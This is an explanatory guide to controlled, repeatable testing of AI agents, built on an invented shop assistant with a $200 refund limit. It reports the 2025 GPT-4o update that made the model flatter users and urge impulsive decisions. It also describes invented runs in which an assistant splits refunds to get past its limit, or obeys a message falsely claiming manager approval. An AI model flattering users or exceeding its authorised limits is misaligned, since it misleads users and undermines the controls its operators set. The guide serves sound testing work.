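# Repeatable testing of AI models: recording versions, conditions and scenarios so that fixes can be rechecked

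## What a controlled test of an AI model is

A controlled test of an AI model is a comparison in which the tester changes one thing, such as the model's version or its instructions, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the results differ. Teams mostly run such tests to check fixes. After an engineer changes an AI system to stop it misbehaving, the team needs to know whether the misbehaviour has gone and whether the change broke anything else. To find out, they must be able to run the same test twice. This is difficult with a language model, the kind of AI that produces text, because it can give different answers to the same question.

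Controlled testing of AI models is a new practice. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". NIST's August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, still asked readers how to define basic terms such as "testing" and "evaluation". Guides therefore often use different names for the same thing.

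In an invented example, an online shop runs a support assistant that answers customers, looks up their orders and can issue refunds. The assistant may refund up to $200 without human approval, and anything larger goes to a member of staff. A customer reports that the assistant refunded more than $200 without approval. The team behind the assistant already keeps 200 test cases, of which 140 use ordinary customer messages and 60 use messages written to make the assistant break its rules. The team wants to find the cause, fix it, and be able to check after the next upgrade that the fix still works.

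### The model and the application

The model is the trained network that produces outputs. The application is the model plus everything the developer has put around it: a system prompt (standing instructions that come before every conversation), tools (functions that the surrounding code runs when the model outputs a request for them), documents, filters and the code that connects them. Customers of the invented shop deal only with the application.

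The application works in a loop. It combines the system prompt, the conversation so far, the refund policy and a list of tools into one long text and sends that to the model. The model outputs either a reply to the customer or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the code runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. People call this kind of application an agent because it takes actions as well as writing text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why such systems vary from run to run, traces this loop through its own customer-support case.

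The distinction matters when something goes wrong, because a team that blames the model may overlook a fault in the code around it. The shop's $200 limit might be a sentence in the system prompt, which holds only if the model follows it. Or it might be a check inside the refund tool, which returns an error for a $340 request whatever the model produced. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a test of an agent covers the model and the code around it working together. A published score for the model alone is therefore weak evidence about the shop's assistant.

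### How a language model produces text

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. At every step the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, based on all the text so far. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and software called the decoder picks one token and adds it to the text. The process then repeats with the longer text.

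The formula has one adjustable number, the temperature T. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token; a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal work this through for a refund request with four possible next actions, each simplified to a single token, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The last column below is a further calculation from their probabilities: the chance that two separate runs pick the same action.

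| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate to a human | Ask a question | Deny the request | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.47 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.32 |

At temperature 1 the model clearly favours looking up the order, and still two runs differ more often than they agree.

A tester can set the temperature to 0, which makes most software skip the draw and always take the top-scoring token. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes responses at temperature 0 as "mostly deterministic", with a small amount of variation still possible. This variation comes from how providers run their servers. A tester can also fix the seed, the number that starts the sequence of pseudo-random draws. The draws will then be the same if the model, software, hardware and input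 are also the same, but someone who uses a model through a provider's service controls only some of these.

On many recent models the tester cannot set the temperature, so the older advice to "test at temperature zero" no longer works for them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless reasoning effort is "none", which GPT-6 Astra does not support. Anthropic returns an error for any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and its *Claude Platform release notes* warn that setting the temperature can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5.

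The remaining setting is reasoning effort. Before answering, many models generate reasoning tokens, which are working text that the user usually does not see. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. A higher effort level generally means more of this text. The setting can change actions as well as prose. Anthropic's *Effort* reports that a lower level also leads to fewer and terser tool calls, and that in long agent prompts Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a check at the lowest level. A refund assistant, for example, could skip the check that compares the amount with the limit. Effort is not a strict budget, so the number of tokens can vary even when the level is fixed. Temperature and reasoning effort are both inference settings, the choices that shape how a model generates its output.

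### One run is one draw

A model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already produced, so an early difference can grow. In a chat, this may only change the wording. Hydari and Iqbal point out that in an agent, a few different tokens can turn a request to look up an order into a request to escalate the case. The tool then returns a different result, and the rest of the run builds on it.

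So a test case has a distribution of possible outputs, and each run draws one of them. Suppose the invented assistant breaks the refund limit in one out of ten runs of a particular conversation. An engineer who reruns that conversation once after the complaint has a nine in ten chance of seeing correct behaviour, even though nothing has been fixed. The engineer might then change the system prompt, rerun the conversation once more, see correct behaviour again and credit the change. The team needs to measure how often the failure happens before and after the change.

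### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over unchanged

A conventional software test gives a function an input and compares the output with the one correct answer. For example, a function that adds 8% tax to $100 must return $108. The same code with the same input normally gives the same result, so one run is enough to show whether the function passes the test.

Neither assumption holds for a test of the shop's assistant. When a customer asks for a $340 refund, the assistant might reply that a colleague will look into the request, or that refunds of this size need approval and the request is now with the returns desk. Both replies are right, but a test that expects the exact wording of the first would fail the second. Worse, the test could pass a run in which the assistant wrote the expected "I've passed this to a colleague" after the refund tool had already paid out the money. Anthropic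 separates the transcript of a run from its outcome for this reason. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

Testers check an agent's actions instead of requiring its answer to match an exact text. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026), two Google engineers writing about coding agents, test for steps such as tool calls rather than "final string equality". Their sample test asks an agent about the weather in a Californian town and passes if the agent called the web search tool, however it worded the answer. In a sample refund test from Anthropic, code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the refund was no more than $100 and that the database shows the refund as processed. A second model judges whether the reply showed empathy.

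The central check for the invented shop is equally simple. It confirms that no refund above $200 was issued without a human approval on file. This is as exact as any conventional test, so much of ordinary testing practice still applies when the test checks actions. However, a single run is no longer enough. Mullen and Gunderman advise against blocking a code change on one noisy result and prefer to follow pass rates over batches of runs.

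### Scenarios, graders and regressions

A scenario is one test case, consisting of an input or conversation, its starting conditions and the required behaviour. Anthropic calls this a "task", and others call it a "test item". In one of the invented shop's scenarios, a customer asks for a refund on a $340 coat that arrived nine days ago. The starting conditions are the order in the database and the refund policy in force. The required behaviour is to pass the case to staff without issuing a refund.

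An expected input is one that ordinary users are likely to send, including awkward and unusual messages. For example, a customer might ask in one message for $120 back on a lamp and $130 on a rug. The request is made in good faith, but the total is over the limit, and the team may find that it never decided what should happen. An adversarial input is one written to make the system break its rules or fail, such as a message from a "store manager" who claims to have approved the $340 already. The shop's 200 scenarios form a scenario set, a fixed, numbered collection that the team reruns after each change.

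The grader decides whether an output passes. It can be code, a person or a second model.

A regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it. A fix can easily cause one. If the shop's team adds a stern sentence about the limit to the system prompt, the over-limit refunds may stop, but the assistant may also start referring $30 refund requests to staff. The 140 scenarios with expected inputs are there partly to catch this. Anthropic recommends that regression tests pass nearly 100% of the time, so that a drop in the score is a sign that something has broken.

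### What "controlled" means

Suppose the shop's team moves to a newer model and rewrites the system prompt in the same week, and the over-limit refunds stop. Nobody can tell which change fixed the problem. If a colleague later shortens the prompt, the failure may come back. If the team had made one change at a time and run the scenario set after each, it could have told which one stopped the refunds.

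Holding the rest constant takes care, because a setting can change without anyone touching it. Claude Opus 5 runs at high effort by default and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium. Anthropic notes that a request that omits the effort level therefore runs one level lower on the newer model. A tester who changes only the model's name in such a request also changes the effort level.

Defects in the testing code can also cause score differences that have little to do with how good the models are. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts a case from Buleandra, of Anthropic's Applied AI team, in which a newer model scored better than an older one on a set of database tasks. The newer model tended to limit how many rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the testing code. After Buleandra repaired the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

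How much to hold constant depends on the question. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends keeping the scoring criteria and graders the same in every comparison. Prompts and settings may need to differ if a tester wants to know the most that each of two models can do. But a team rechecking a fix should keep everything except the fix the same, including the data the application reads, because the second run is a different test if the coat order in the shop's live database has changed since the first.

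Repeatability means getting consistent results when the same team reruns the same test under the same conditions. Reproducibility means getting them when someone else reruns the test from the first team's record. *Artifact Review and Badging*, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, makes much the same distinction for research papers. ACM's definition of reproducibility requires the same measurement "with stated precision" over multiple trials. This suits language models well, because two teams can agree that the assistant breaks the limit in roughly one run out of ten even if they never see the same sentence twice. Older computing papers may use "reproducibility" differently, because ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains.

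### The steps of the work

For the invented shop, the work goes in this order:

1. Choose the scenarios, with expected and adversarial inputs, and add one built from the customer's report.
2. Decide what counts as a pass in each scenario, and which grader will judge it.
3. Record the versions of the model and the application, the inference settings and the other conditions in a test record, the stored account of the test with its inputs, outputs and scores.
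4. Run the scenarios several times with nothing changed, to see how much the results vary.
5. Work out how many runs a before-and-after comparison needs.
6. Measure how often the adversarial inputs succeed against the unfixed assistant.
7. Reproduce the reported failure and find its cause.
8. Make the fix and change nothing else, then rerun the failing scenario and the whole set under the recorded conditions.
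9. Decide how far the result applies beyond the scenarios tested, and keep the set for the next change.

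## Choosing the scenarios

The shop's team starts by writing down the claim it wants to test. "The assistant handles refunds correctly" is too vague, because two testers could read it differently and write different tests. A better version is "The assistant never refunds more than $200 in one conversation without a human approval on file, and it pays the smaller refunds that the policy allows." Under this version, the assistant needs human approval to refund both the customer's $120 lamp and $130 rug, because the two requests count together. The team needs separate scenarios to test the $200 limit and to test whether the assistant pays the smaller refunds.

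In its July 2026 best-practice document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, acknowledge what they leave out, and measure distinct components separately. The shop's claim leaves out tone, speed and questions about deliveries, so a good result tells us nothing about those. Even specialists often skip this step. *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning AI evaluations written by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, cites a 2021 analysis in which Blodgett and colleagues found that four tests of fairness in language processing all had severe weaknesses in how they defined what they measured.

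Carro and colleagues also want teams to register their goals, design and plan before the first run. A team may still change the plan, but it must document and justify any change. Without these records, a team under pressure to ship a fix could drop the scenarios that went badly and report only the rest. A small company can register its plan on a dated page in a shared folder.

### From the claim to a list of cases

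Next the team lists the conditions that could change what the assistant does. For the invented shop the list might look like this:

| Condition | Values to cover |
|---|---|
| Amount | Well under $200; exactly $200; $201; well over $200 |
| Requests | One item; several items in one message; several items over several messages |
| Approval | None; on file; claimed by the customer but not on file |
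| Age of the order | Inside the return period; outside it |
| Point in the conversation | First message; after a long exchange |

The scenarios include an amount of exactly $200 because the limit is "up to $200", and an engineer rewriting the system prompt can easily change that to "under $200".

These values make 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 combinations. If the team ran each one ten times, it would have 1,440 conversations to grade for a single rule. Software testers commonly compromise by including every pair of values in at least one scenario. The two longest rows in the table have four and three values, so covering every pair takes at least 12 scenarios. This approach can miss faults that appear only when three conditions coincide, but the team can add scenarios by hand where it suspects such faults.

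The wording of the scenarios should come from real use where possible. Anthropic advises teams to begin with the checks they already make by hand before each release, then add the failures from the bug tracker and support queue that hurt users most. It considers 20 to 50 simple tasks a good start, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects that a small set can detect. A mature agent needs more and harder tasks. Real messages are untidy in ways that testers seldom invent. A customer may paste an order number with a digit missing, or ask about the refund in the last line of a complaint about the courier. The team should remove names and addresses before storing such messages.

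Past failures make good scenarios because they have actually happened, and a later section describes how to build a scenario from an incident. But they don't cover rules that nobody has broken yet. To cover those, the team can go through the refund policy and the system prompt line by line and check that each rule has at least one scenario. If a scenario's required behaviour doesn't follow from any rule, the rules have a gap and someone must have guessed what the model should do.

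A public benchmark, a test set that anyone can run, cannot replace the shop's own scenarios. τ2-Bench, for example, has one model play a customer while the agent under test handles the request, but it does not include the shop's $200 limit. Public test items can also end up in a model's training data. The International Network warns that a model trained on them may score higher than it would on unseen items, which is a good reason for the shop to keep its own scenarios private.

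When a scenario is a conversation, the team can script the customer's messages in advance or have a second model play the customer, which Anthropic says tests of conversational agents often require. A script stays the same in every run, but if the assistant asks an unexpected question, the next scripted message won't answer it. A simulated customer can answer, but its messages can also vary between runs. For a rule as simple as the refund limit, a script of one or two messages is usually enough.

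### Writing the required behaviour

Anthropic considers a scenario well written if two experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict on a given run. If the shop's two most experienced returns clerks disagree about whether a 31-day-old order qualifies, the team has to settle the policy before it can test the assistant.

The assistant must also be able to work out the required behaviour from the information it is given. Anthropic describes a fault of this kind in Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark in which agents do software and other technical work on the command line. If a task requires a script but doesn't specify where to save it, and the checking code looks in one particular folder, a capable agent can fail by saving it elsewhere. The shop would make the same mistake if a scenario required the assistant to refer a case to the "returns desk" when the system prompt doesn't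 include one.

Two quick checks catch many such faults. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), Justin Bauer, who reviews tasks for the benchmark, describes running each task with a known correct solution, which must get full marks, and with an agent that does nothing, which must get zero. A scenario can easily fail the second check. If the only required behaviour for the $340 coat were "issue no refund above $200", an assistant that crashed on startup would pass, so the scenario must also require the assistant to refer the case to staff.

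These checks do not catch everything. After the Terminal-Bench team had put its tasks through them and several other reviews, Bauer looked again at the hardest tasks and found a few that no agent could solve as written. In some, the instructions didn't match what the checking code tested for, and in others the time limit was too short.

### Matched pairs

If the set contained only forbidden requests, an assistant could score better by issuing fewer refunds of any kind. Anthropic recommends testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not, because "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization". For a rule such as the refund limit, the team can do this by pairing each forbidden request with a legitimate one that is as similar as possible.

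Here is one pair for the invented shop:

| | Forbidden request | Legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| Order in the database | One coat, $340, delivered nine days ago | One coat, $140, delivered nine days ago |
| Approval on file | None | None |
| Customer's message | "The coat doesn't fit and I've sent it back. Can you refund me today?" | The same message |
| Required behaviour | Pass the case to staff and pay nothing | Refund $140 without involving staff |
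| The assistant fails if | It pays any part of the $340, or never passes the case on | It pays nothing, pays the wrong amount or passes the case to staff |

The two scenarios differ only in price. The customer does not mention the price, so the assistant has to look up the order and compare the amount with the limit. An assistant that has only learned to respond cautiously to the word "refund" will treat both scenarios the same way and fail one of them.

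The choice of partner determines which bad fixes the pair can catch. If an engineer changes the refund tool to block every payment above $200, both scenarios in this pair pass, even though the tool also blocks refunds that staff have approved. To catch that, the team needs to pair the forbidden request with a request to refund the same $340 coat with an approval on file. The adversarial scenario with the pretend store manager can also be paired with a legitimate one, in which a real manager has recorded the approval.

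The pairs are most useful when the team counts a pair as passed only if both halves pass. With 20 pairs, an assistant that refers every refund to staff passes all 20 forbidden halves, as does one that follows the limit. If the team averages over all 40 scenarios, the over-cautious assistant scores 50%, and so does one that pays every request. Under pair scoring, those two assistants score 0 out of 20, and the one that follows the limit scores 20.

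### The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

One study shows how badly a one-sided set of scenarios can mislead. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI models that newer ones have long since replaced. One of its tests consisted of 500 questions asking whether a given number, such as 17077, was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

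The fall in accuracy got most of the attention. Confino (2023) reported in the *Fortune* article *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went...* that ChatGPT's accuracy on a simple maths problem had fallen from 98% to 2%. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had got worse, and the study seemed to confirm it.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report that all 500 numbers in the questions were prime, so the right answer was always yes. A program that always printed "yes" would have scored 100%, and one that always printed "no" would have scored 0%.

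They then tested the models on 500 composite numbers, which the original test had lacked. Each was the product of two primes and in the same range as the original numbers. They left out any with a factor below 30, so that a model could not spot the answer from the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. On a set with equal numbers of primes and composites, both versions of GPT-4 would have scored close to 50%, the score of a model that gives the same answer every time.

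The transcripts support this reading. Chen and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, and in March GPT-4 appeared to do so, with answers averaging 821 characters. In June the average was under 4 characters, enough for a bare "No". The shorter answers need not mean that GPT-4 had lost a skill, because the longer ones could also skip the calculation. In one that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, GPT-4 listed the primes it would need to divide by, up to 139, and then stated that none of them divided 19997, without showing any division. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the models were mostly guessing in both months.

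Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers to the same questions had changed almost completely in three months. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a shift like this can break a product built on the model. But they object to the conclusion that GPT-4 had lost an ability, because a test using only prime numbers cannot distinguish a loss of ability from a change in the model's default guess.

The same study contains a second one-sided set, which is closer to the shop's problem. Chen and colleagues wrote 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, and the researchers thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer. That may be right, but the set contained no harmless questions, so a model that had started refusing those as well would have produced the same numbers.

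### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Matched pairs help only with behaviour that somebody thought to test. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Its replies flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the rollout on April 25 and began to withdraw the update three days later.

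OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update's offline evaluations, which were run on stored inputs before release, generally looked good, and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

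OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Checking which test covered each rule in that document would have shown, before the release, that none covered sycophancy, so the good scores did not measure it. This check would not have guaranteed a good test, since sycophancy is harder to grade than a refund.

The other warning came from experienced staff, who talk to each new OpenAI model before launch. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the other results were positive. The company later called this the wrong decision and began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to letting such impressions block a launch, even when the measurements look good.

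This is a reason for the invented shop to have a few people use the assistant without a script before each release. If a tester says that the assistant now offers discounts unusually readily, the team can look for a rule about discounts and write scenarios for it. OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, but its early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. A team that has tested each change separately therefore still has to run the whole set of scenarios on the combination it intends to release.

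### Keeping some scenarios unseen

An engineer fixing the refund problem will rewrite the system prompt, run some scenarios, read the failures and rewrite it again. After twenty rounds the prompt suits those scenarios, perhaps because it now mentions details from them, such as coats. A good score on them no longer shows that the assistant will handle other requests well. The International Network calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

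Its document recommends dividing the scenarios into three parts with no overlap:

| Part | Use | Suggested size |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory set | Trying things by hand and reading the outputs | A small number of items, such as 2 to 5 |
| Tuning set | Comparing prompts and settings while the work goes on | Typically 70–80% of the items |
| Evaluation set | The final reported result, after all tuning has finished | Typically 20–30% of the items |

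Nobody doing the tuning should look at the evaluation set until the end. The evaluators should also record how they made the split and why. For a fuller account of the method, the Network refers readers to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute's checklist includes running a pilot study and preventing data from leaking between the parts of the split.

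The Network describes these percentages as a rule of thumb and a starting point, and says that the right split depends on the case. The absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more than its percentage share, so a team with a very large collection doesn't need to use 70% of it for tuning. The Network wrote this advice for finding the prompts and settings that bring out what a model can do, which is a different task from the shop's. It excludes tests of agents and adversarial testing from the document's scope, though it adds that many of the practices apply to agents too.

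The same principle applies to a fix, though the numbers may not. The shop could divide its 200 scenarios into 4 for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for evaluation. If it keeps the original proportions, the evaluation set will have 35 expected inputs and 15 adversarial ones. This is so few that one adversarial scenario changing from pass to fail lowers the overall score by 2 percentage points and the adversarial score by almost 7. A team mainly worried about attacks might put 30 adversarial scenarios in the evaluation set and accept a smaller tuning set.

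Both halves of a matched pair belong in the same set, because an engineer who has spent a week on the $140 coat has in effect seen the $340 coat as well. The same goes for near-copies, such as five scenarios that the team made from one complaint by changing the product. The scenario built from the reported failure has to go into the exploratory or tuning set, since the engineer will be looking at it throughout the work. The evaluation set becomes a little less useful each time the team reads its results and changes something in response. A later section covers this problem.

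### Version numbers

The shop will change its scenario set over time, adding scenarios after complaints, correcting mistakes and deleting cases about products it no longer sells. Each change can move the score even if the assistant stays the same. Suppose the assistant passes 190 of 200 scenarios, or 95%. The team then adds ten scenarios from recent complaints, and the assistant passes two of them. The score is now 192 out of 210, or 91.4%, and a manager who sees only the two percentages will think the assistant has got worse.

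Every scenario set needs a version number, and every score needs to be recorded with the version of the set it came from. Terminal-Bench's maintainers, for example, publish each change to their set. In August 2026, they released version 4.0, which cut the set from 74 tasks to 66. Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the benchmark, says on its page for *Terminal-Bench 4.0* that they removed eight tasks and revised 20. Terminal-Bench's own announcement puts the number of fixed tasks at 19.

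The maintainers removed two tasks because every current model they considered solved them in all five attempts, so the tasks no longer distinguished between models. They dropped two more because models refused to do them, two because solutions had become public, and two because of unresolved problems with quality or compatibility. They also gave agents more memory and processing power, and set an eight-hour time limit for every task. According to Bauer, agents had been failing some tasks in version 3.0 only because they had too little time or too few computing resources.

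Six models have scores on both 3.0 and 4.0 with the same surrounding agent software. The 3.0 scores come from Terminal-Bench and the 4.0 scores from Snorkel AI.

| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 33.8% | 44.5% | +10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 37.3% | +2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 21.1% | 23.6% | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.8% | 21.5% | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3% | 17.3% | +3.0 |
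| Sonnet 5 | 14.6% | 12.4% | −2.2 |

Snorkel AI gives a margin of about 3 to 4 points for each of the 4.0 scores, so most of these differences could be noise. Fable 5's gain is too large to be noise. It went from just behind GPT-5.6 Sol to seven points ahead, although neither model changed. No fixed correction would convert 3.0 scores into 4.0 scores, because some of the changes lower scores and others raise them. Removing tasks that every agent solves lowers scores. For example, an agent that solved 25 of 74 tasks would score 33.8%, but if two of the tasks it solved were removed, it would score 31.9% (23 of 72). Longer time limits raise scores, but only for agents that used to run out of time.

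An earlier revision changed the ranking less. In May 2026 the maintainers fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that the accuracy of the model Opus 4.6, run in the agent program Claude Code, improved by 12.1% on the corrected set. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents on the two versions and found that their order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. A revision can therefore make scores incomparable while barely changing the ranking, but testers can only find this out by running the agents on both versions.

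Version numbers usually have three parts, as in 4.0.0, and the rules for raising each part differ. Under Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* scheme, the number shows what a tester must do with old results:

| Part that goes up | What changed | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| First | Tasks, prompts, data, tools or computing resources | Run the agent again |
| Second | Only the code that checks the results | Grade the saved outputs again |
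| Third | Documentation and other details that do not affect scores | Keep them |

The maintainers apply this to each task as well as to the whole set, so nobody has to rerun unchanged tasks when a new version comes out. Snorkel AI's summary of version 4.1, from November 2026, fits the second row because it describes the same 66 tasks with corrections to the checking code.

The International Network also suggests three-part version numbers, but with the second part raised for additions and adjustments and the first only for significant design changes. If the shop adds one scenario to version 1.0.0, the new version is 2.0.0 under Terminal-Bench's rule and 1.1.0 under the Network's. Either rule works as long as the team records which one it uses. Terminal-Bench's is more convenient for rechecking fixes because the number shows whether an old score still counts.

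When the shop adds the scenario from the customer's complaint, it can keep the comparison fair in two ways. It can run both the old assistant and the fixed one on all 201 scenarios, or it can leave the new scenario out of the total and compare them on the original 200, provided nobody has edited those in the meantime. The first way takes more runs, but only the first shows how often the old assistant fails the scenario that prompted the fix.

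## Deciding what counts as a pass

Each scenario includes a required behaviour, and a grader decides whether a run met it. Graders make mistakes, and a change in the grader can look like a change in the assistant. If the invented shop's pass rate rises from 90% to 94% after a fix, the team needs to know that the grader stayed the same.

### Code, people and models as graders

Code works well for checking any requirement that the team can state as an exact condition on an action or a value, such as the amount of a refund. It costs little to run and gives the same result every time. In *Eval-driven development*, Girme, Miller and colleagues describe how teams at the travel company Airbnb test their AI features. They recommend code as the first filter, before any model or person looks at an output.

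People are best at deciding the right verdict, especially where a mistake would be serious, but they are slow. At the delivery company DoorDash, one round of human grading for search results took two to five days, and contractors needed weeks of training to apply the rules consistently.

A second model can grade qualities that code cannot measure, such as whether a reply is clear or polite, a method often called "LLM-as-a-judge". The model reads the output and applies a rubric, a written list of what passes and what fails. In Airbnb's sample rubric for readability, a text scores 1 if it reads cleanly and 0 if it has any of the listed faults, such as jargon or a sales pitch. The rubric includes graded examples, such as a sentence that fails because it uses an internal term and ends in an exclamation mark.

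Girme and colleagues advise using a separate grader for each quality, and prefer three to five carefully checked model graders to 20 or 30 noisy ones. They also recommend grading with a different model from the one that produced the output, since models sometimes score their own output more favourably.

The invented shop needs all three kinds of grader. Code checks the money. A model checks that the reply does not promise a refund staff have not yet approved, because an assistant can word such a promise in hundreds of ways. Two returns clerks label a sample of replies so the team can see how often the model grader is wrong.

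### Checking the refund

The code for the refund limit reads the tool calls and the database and ignores the reply. It adds up the refunds paid in the conversation and, if they come to more than $200, looks for a human approval recorded before the payment. For the $340 coat, it also checks that the assistant referred the case to staff. Here are four possible runs of that scenario:

| What the assistant did | Money paid | Case referred | Verdict |
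|---|---|---|---|
| Referred the case | $0 | Yes | Pass |
| Told the customer that a colleague would look into it, but did nothing | $0 | No | Fail |
| Refunded $200, then another $140 | $340 | No | Fail |
| Requested a $340 refund, got an error from the refund tool, then referred the case | $0 | Yes | Pass, with the attempt counted separately |

A grader given only the reply cannot tell the top two runs apart, because the assistant may have written the same sentence in both. The code needs the total because each payment in the third run is within $200, so a check on single tool calls would pass the run.

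The team must decide whether the last run passed. The application stayed within the limit only because the refund tool blocked the payment. The team should count such blocked attempts, since they will become real refunds if an engineer removes the block.

*LITMUS* (2026), a test of whether agents carry out harmful instructions on a real operating system, offers some evidence for checking actions. Its automated graders judged both what the agent wrote and what had changed on the machine, and people labelled the same 351 cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement with the human labels was 0.960 for the verdicts on the machine's state and 0.918 for the verdicts on the text. The gap is small, but checking the machine's state also doesn't depend on a model's reasoning.

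### Testing a model grader against human labels

The clerks must agree with each other before the team can use their labels. If one fails "You should have your money by Friday" and the other passes it, the rubric is unclear. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* uses such disagreements to find the parts of the rubric that need work. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) adds that labellers should ideally not see the grader's verdicts.

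Suppose the team picks 100 labelled replies, 80 that the clerks passed and 20 that they failed, and runs the model grader on them:

| | Clerks passed it | Clerks failed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader passed it** | 76 | 8 (false passes) | 84 |
| **Grader failed it** | 4 (false fails) | 12 | 16 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The grader agrees with the clerks on 88 replies. That sounds good, but a grader that passed everything would agree on 80. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

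κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.88, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side passes and fails replies. In this case pₑ = 0.84 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.20 = 0.704, so κ = 0.176 / 0.296 = 0.59. The grader that passes everything has a κ of 0.

Girme and colleagues suggest testing a grader on 50 to 100 labelled examples, including bad ones, and aiming for percentage agreement in the high 80s or 90s. The shop's grader would meet that target even though it passed 8 of the 20 bad replies, missing 40% of the failures it was built to find.

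Agreement and κ also depend on how common bad replies are. If only 5% of replies were bad and the grader made the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates, the figures would change like this:

| | 20% of replies bad | 5% of replies bad |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 88% | 93% |
| κ | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Bad replies that the grader passes | 40% | 40% |
| Good replies that the grader fails | 5% | 5% |

The team should therefore report the false-pass and false-fail rates as well as agreement and κ. *STALE* (2026), a test of whether agents notice that their stored memories are out of date, does so. Its model grader agreed with people on 95.8% of 240 responses, with a κ of 0.915. It passed 2 of the 133 responses that people had failed and failed 8 of the 107 that they had passed, so its scores are, if anything, slightly too low. The grader for *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a set of data-analysis tasks, made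 more errors in the other direction, with 22 false passes and 9 false fails in a check of 450 answers.

Rare failures are the hardest to catch. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used models to look for faulty pairs in BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs for testing grammar. The models agreed with the majority of human judges on about 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly better than a panel of five people. But faulty pairs made up only 5.5% of the set, and the models found just 9% to 20% of them, while a single person found 47%.

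When a grader does badly, its disagreements with human judgments usually show what to fix. In a simplified example from Airbnb, a grader checking whether answers matched the company's policies agreed with a human expert only 78% of the time, because it was failing accurate paraphrases. After the team clarified the rubric and added examples, agreement rose to 88%. The shop should measure the final error rates on replies it did not use to rewrite the rubric, for the same reason it keeps some scenarios unseen.

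### Consistent graders can still be wrong

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested whether a team can conclude that a model grader is reliable because it gives the same verdicts when rerun. The study covered 21 models and about 541,000 verdicts on three public sets of labelled answers. The graders chose the better of two answers, and the researchers repeated the comparisons and swapped the order of the answers.

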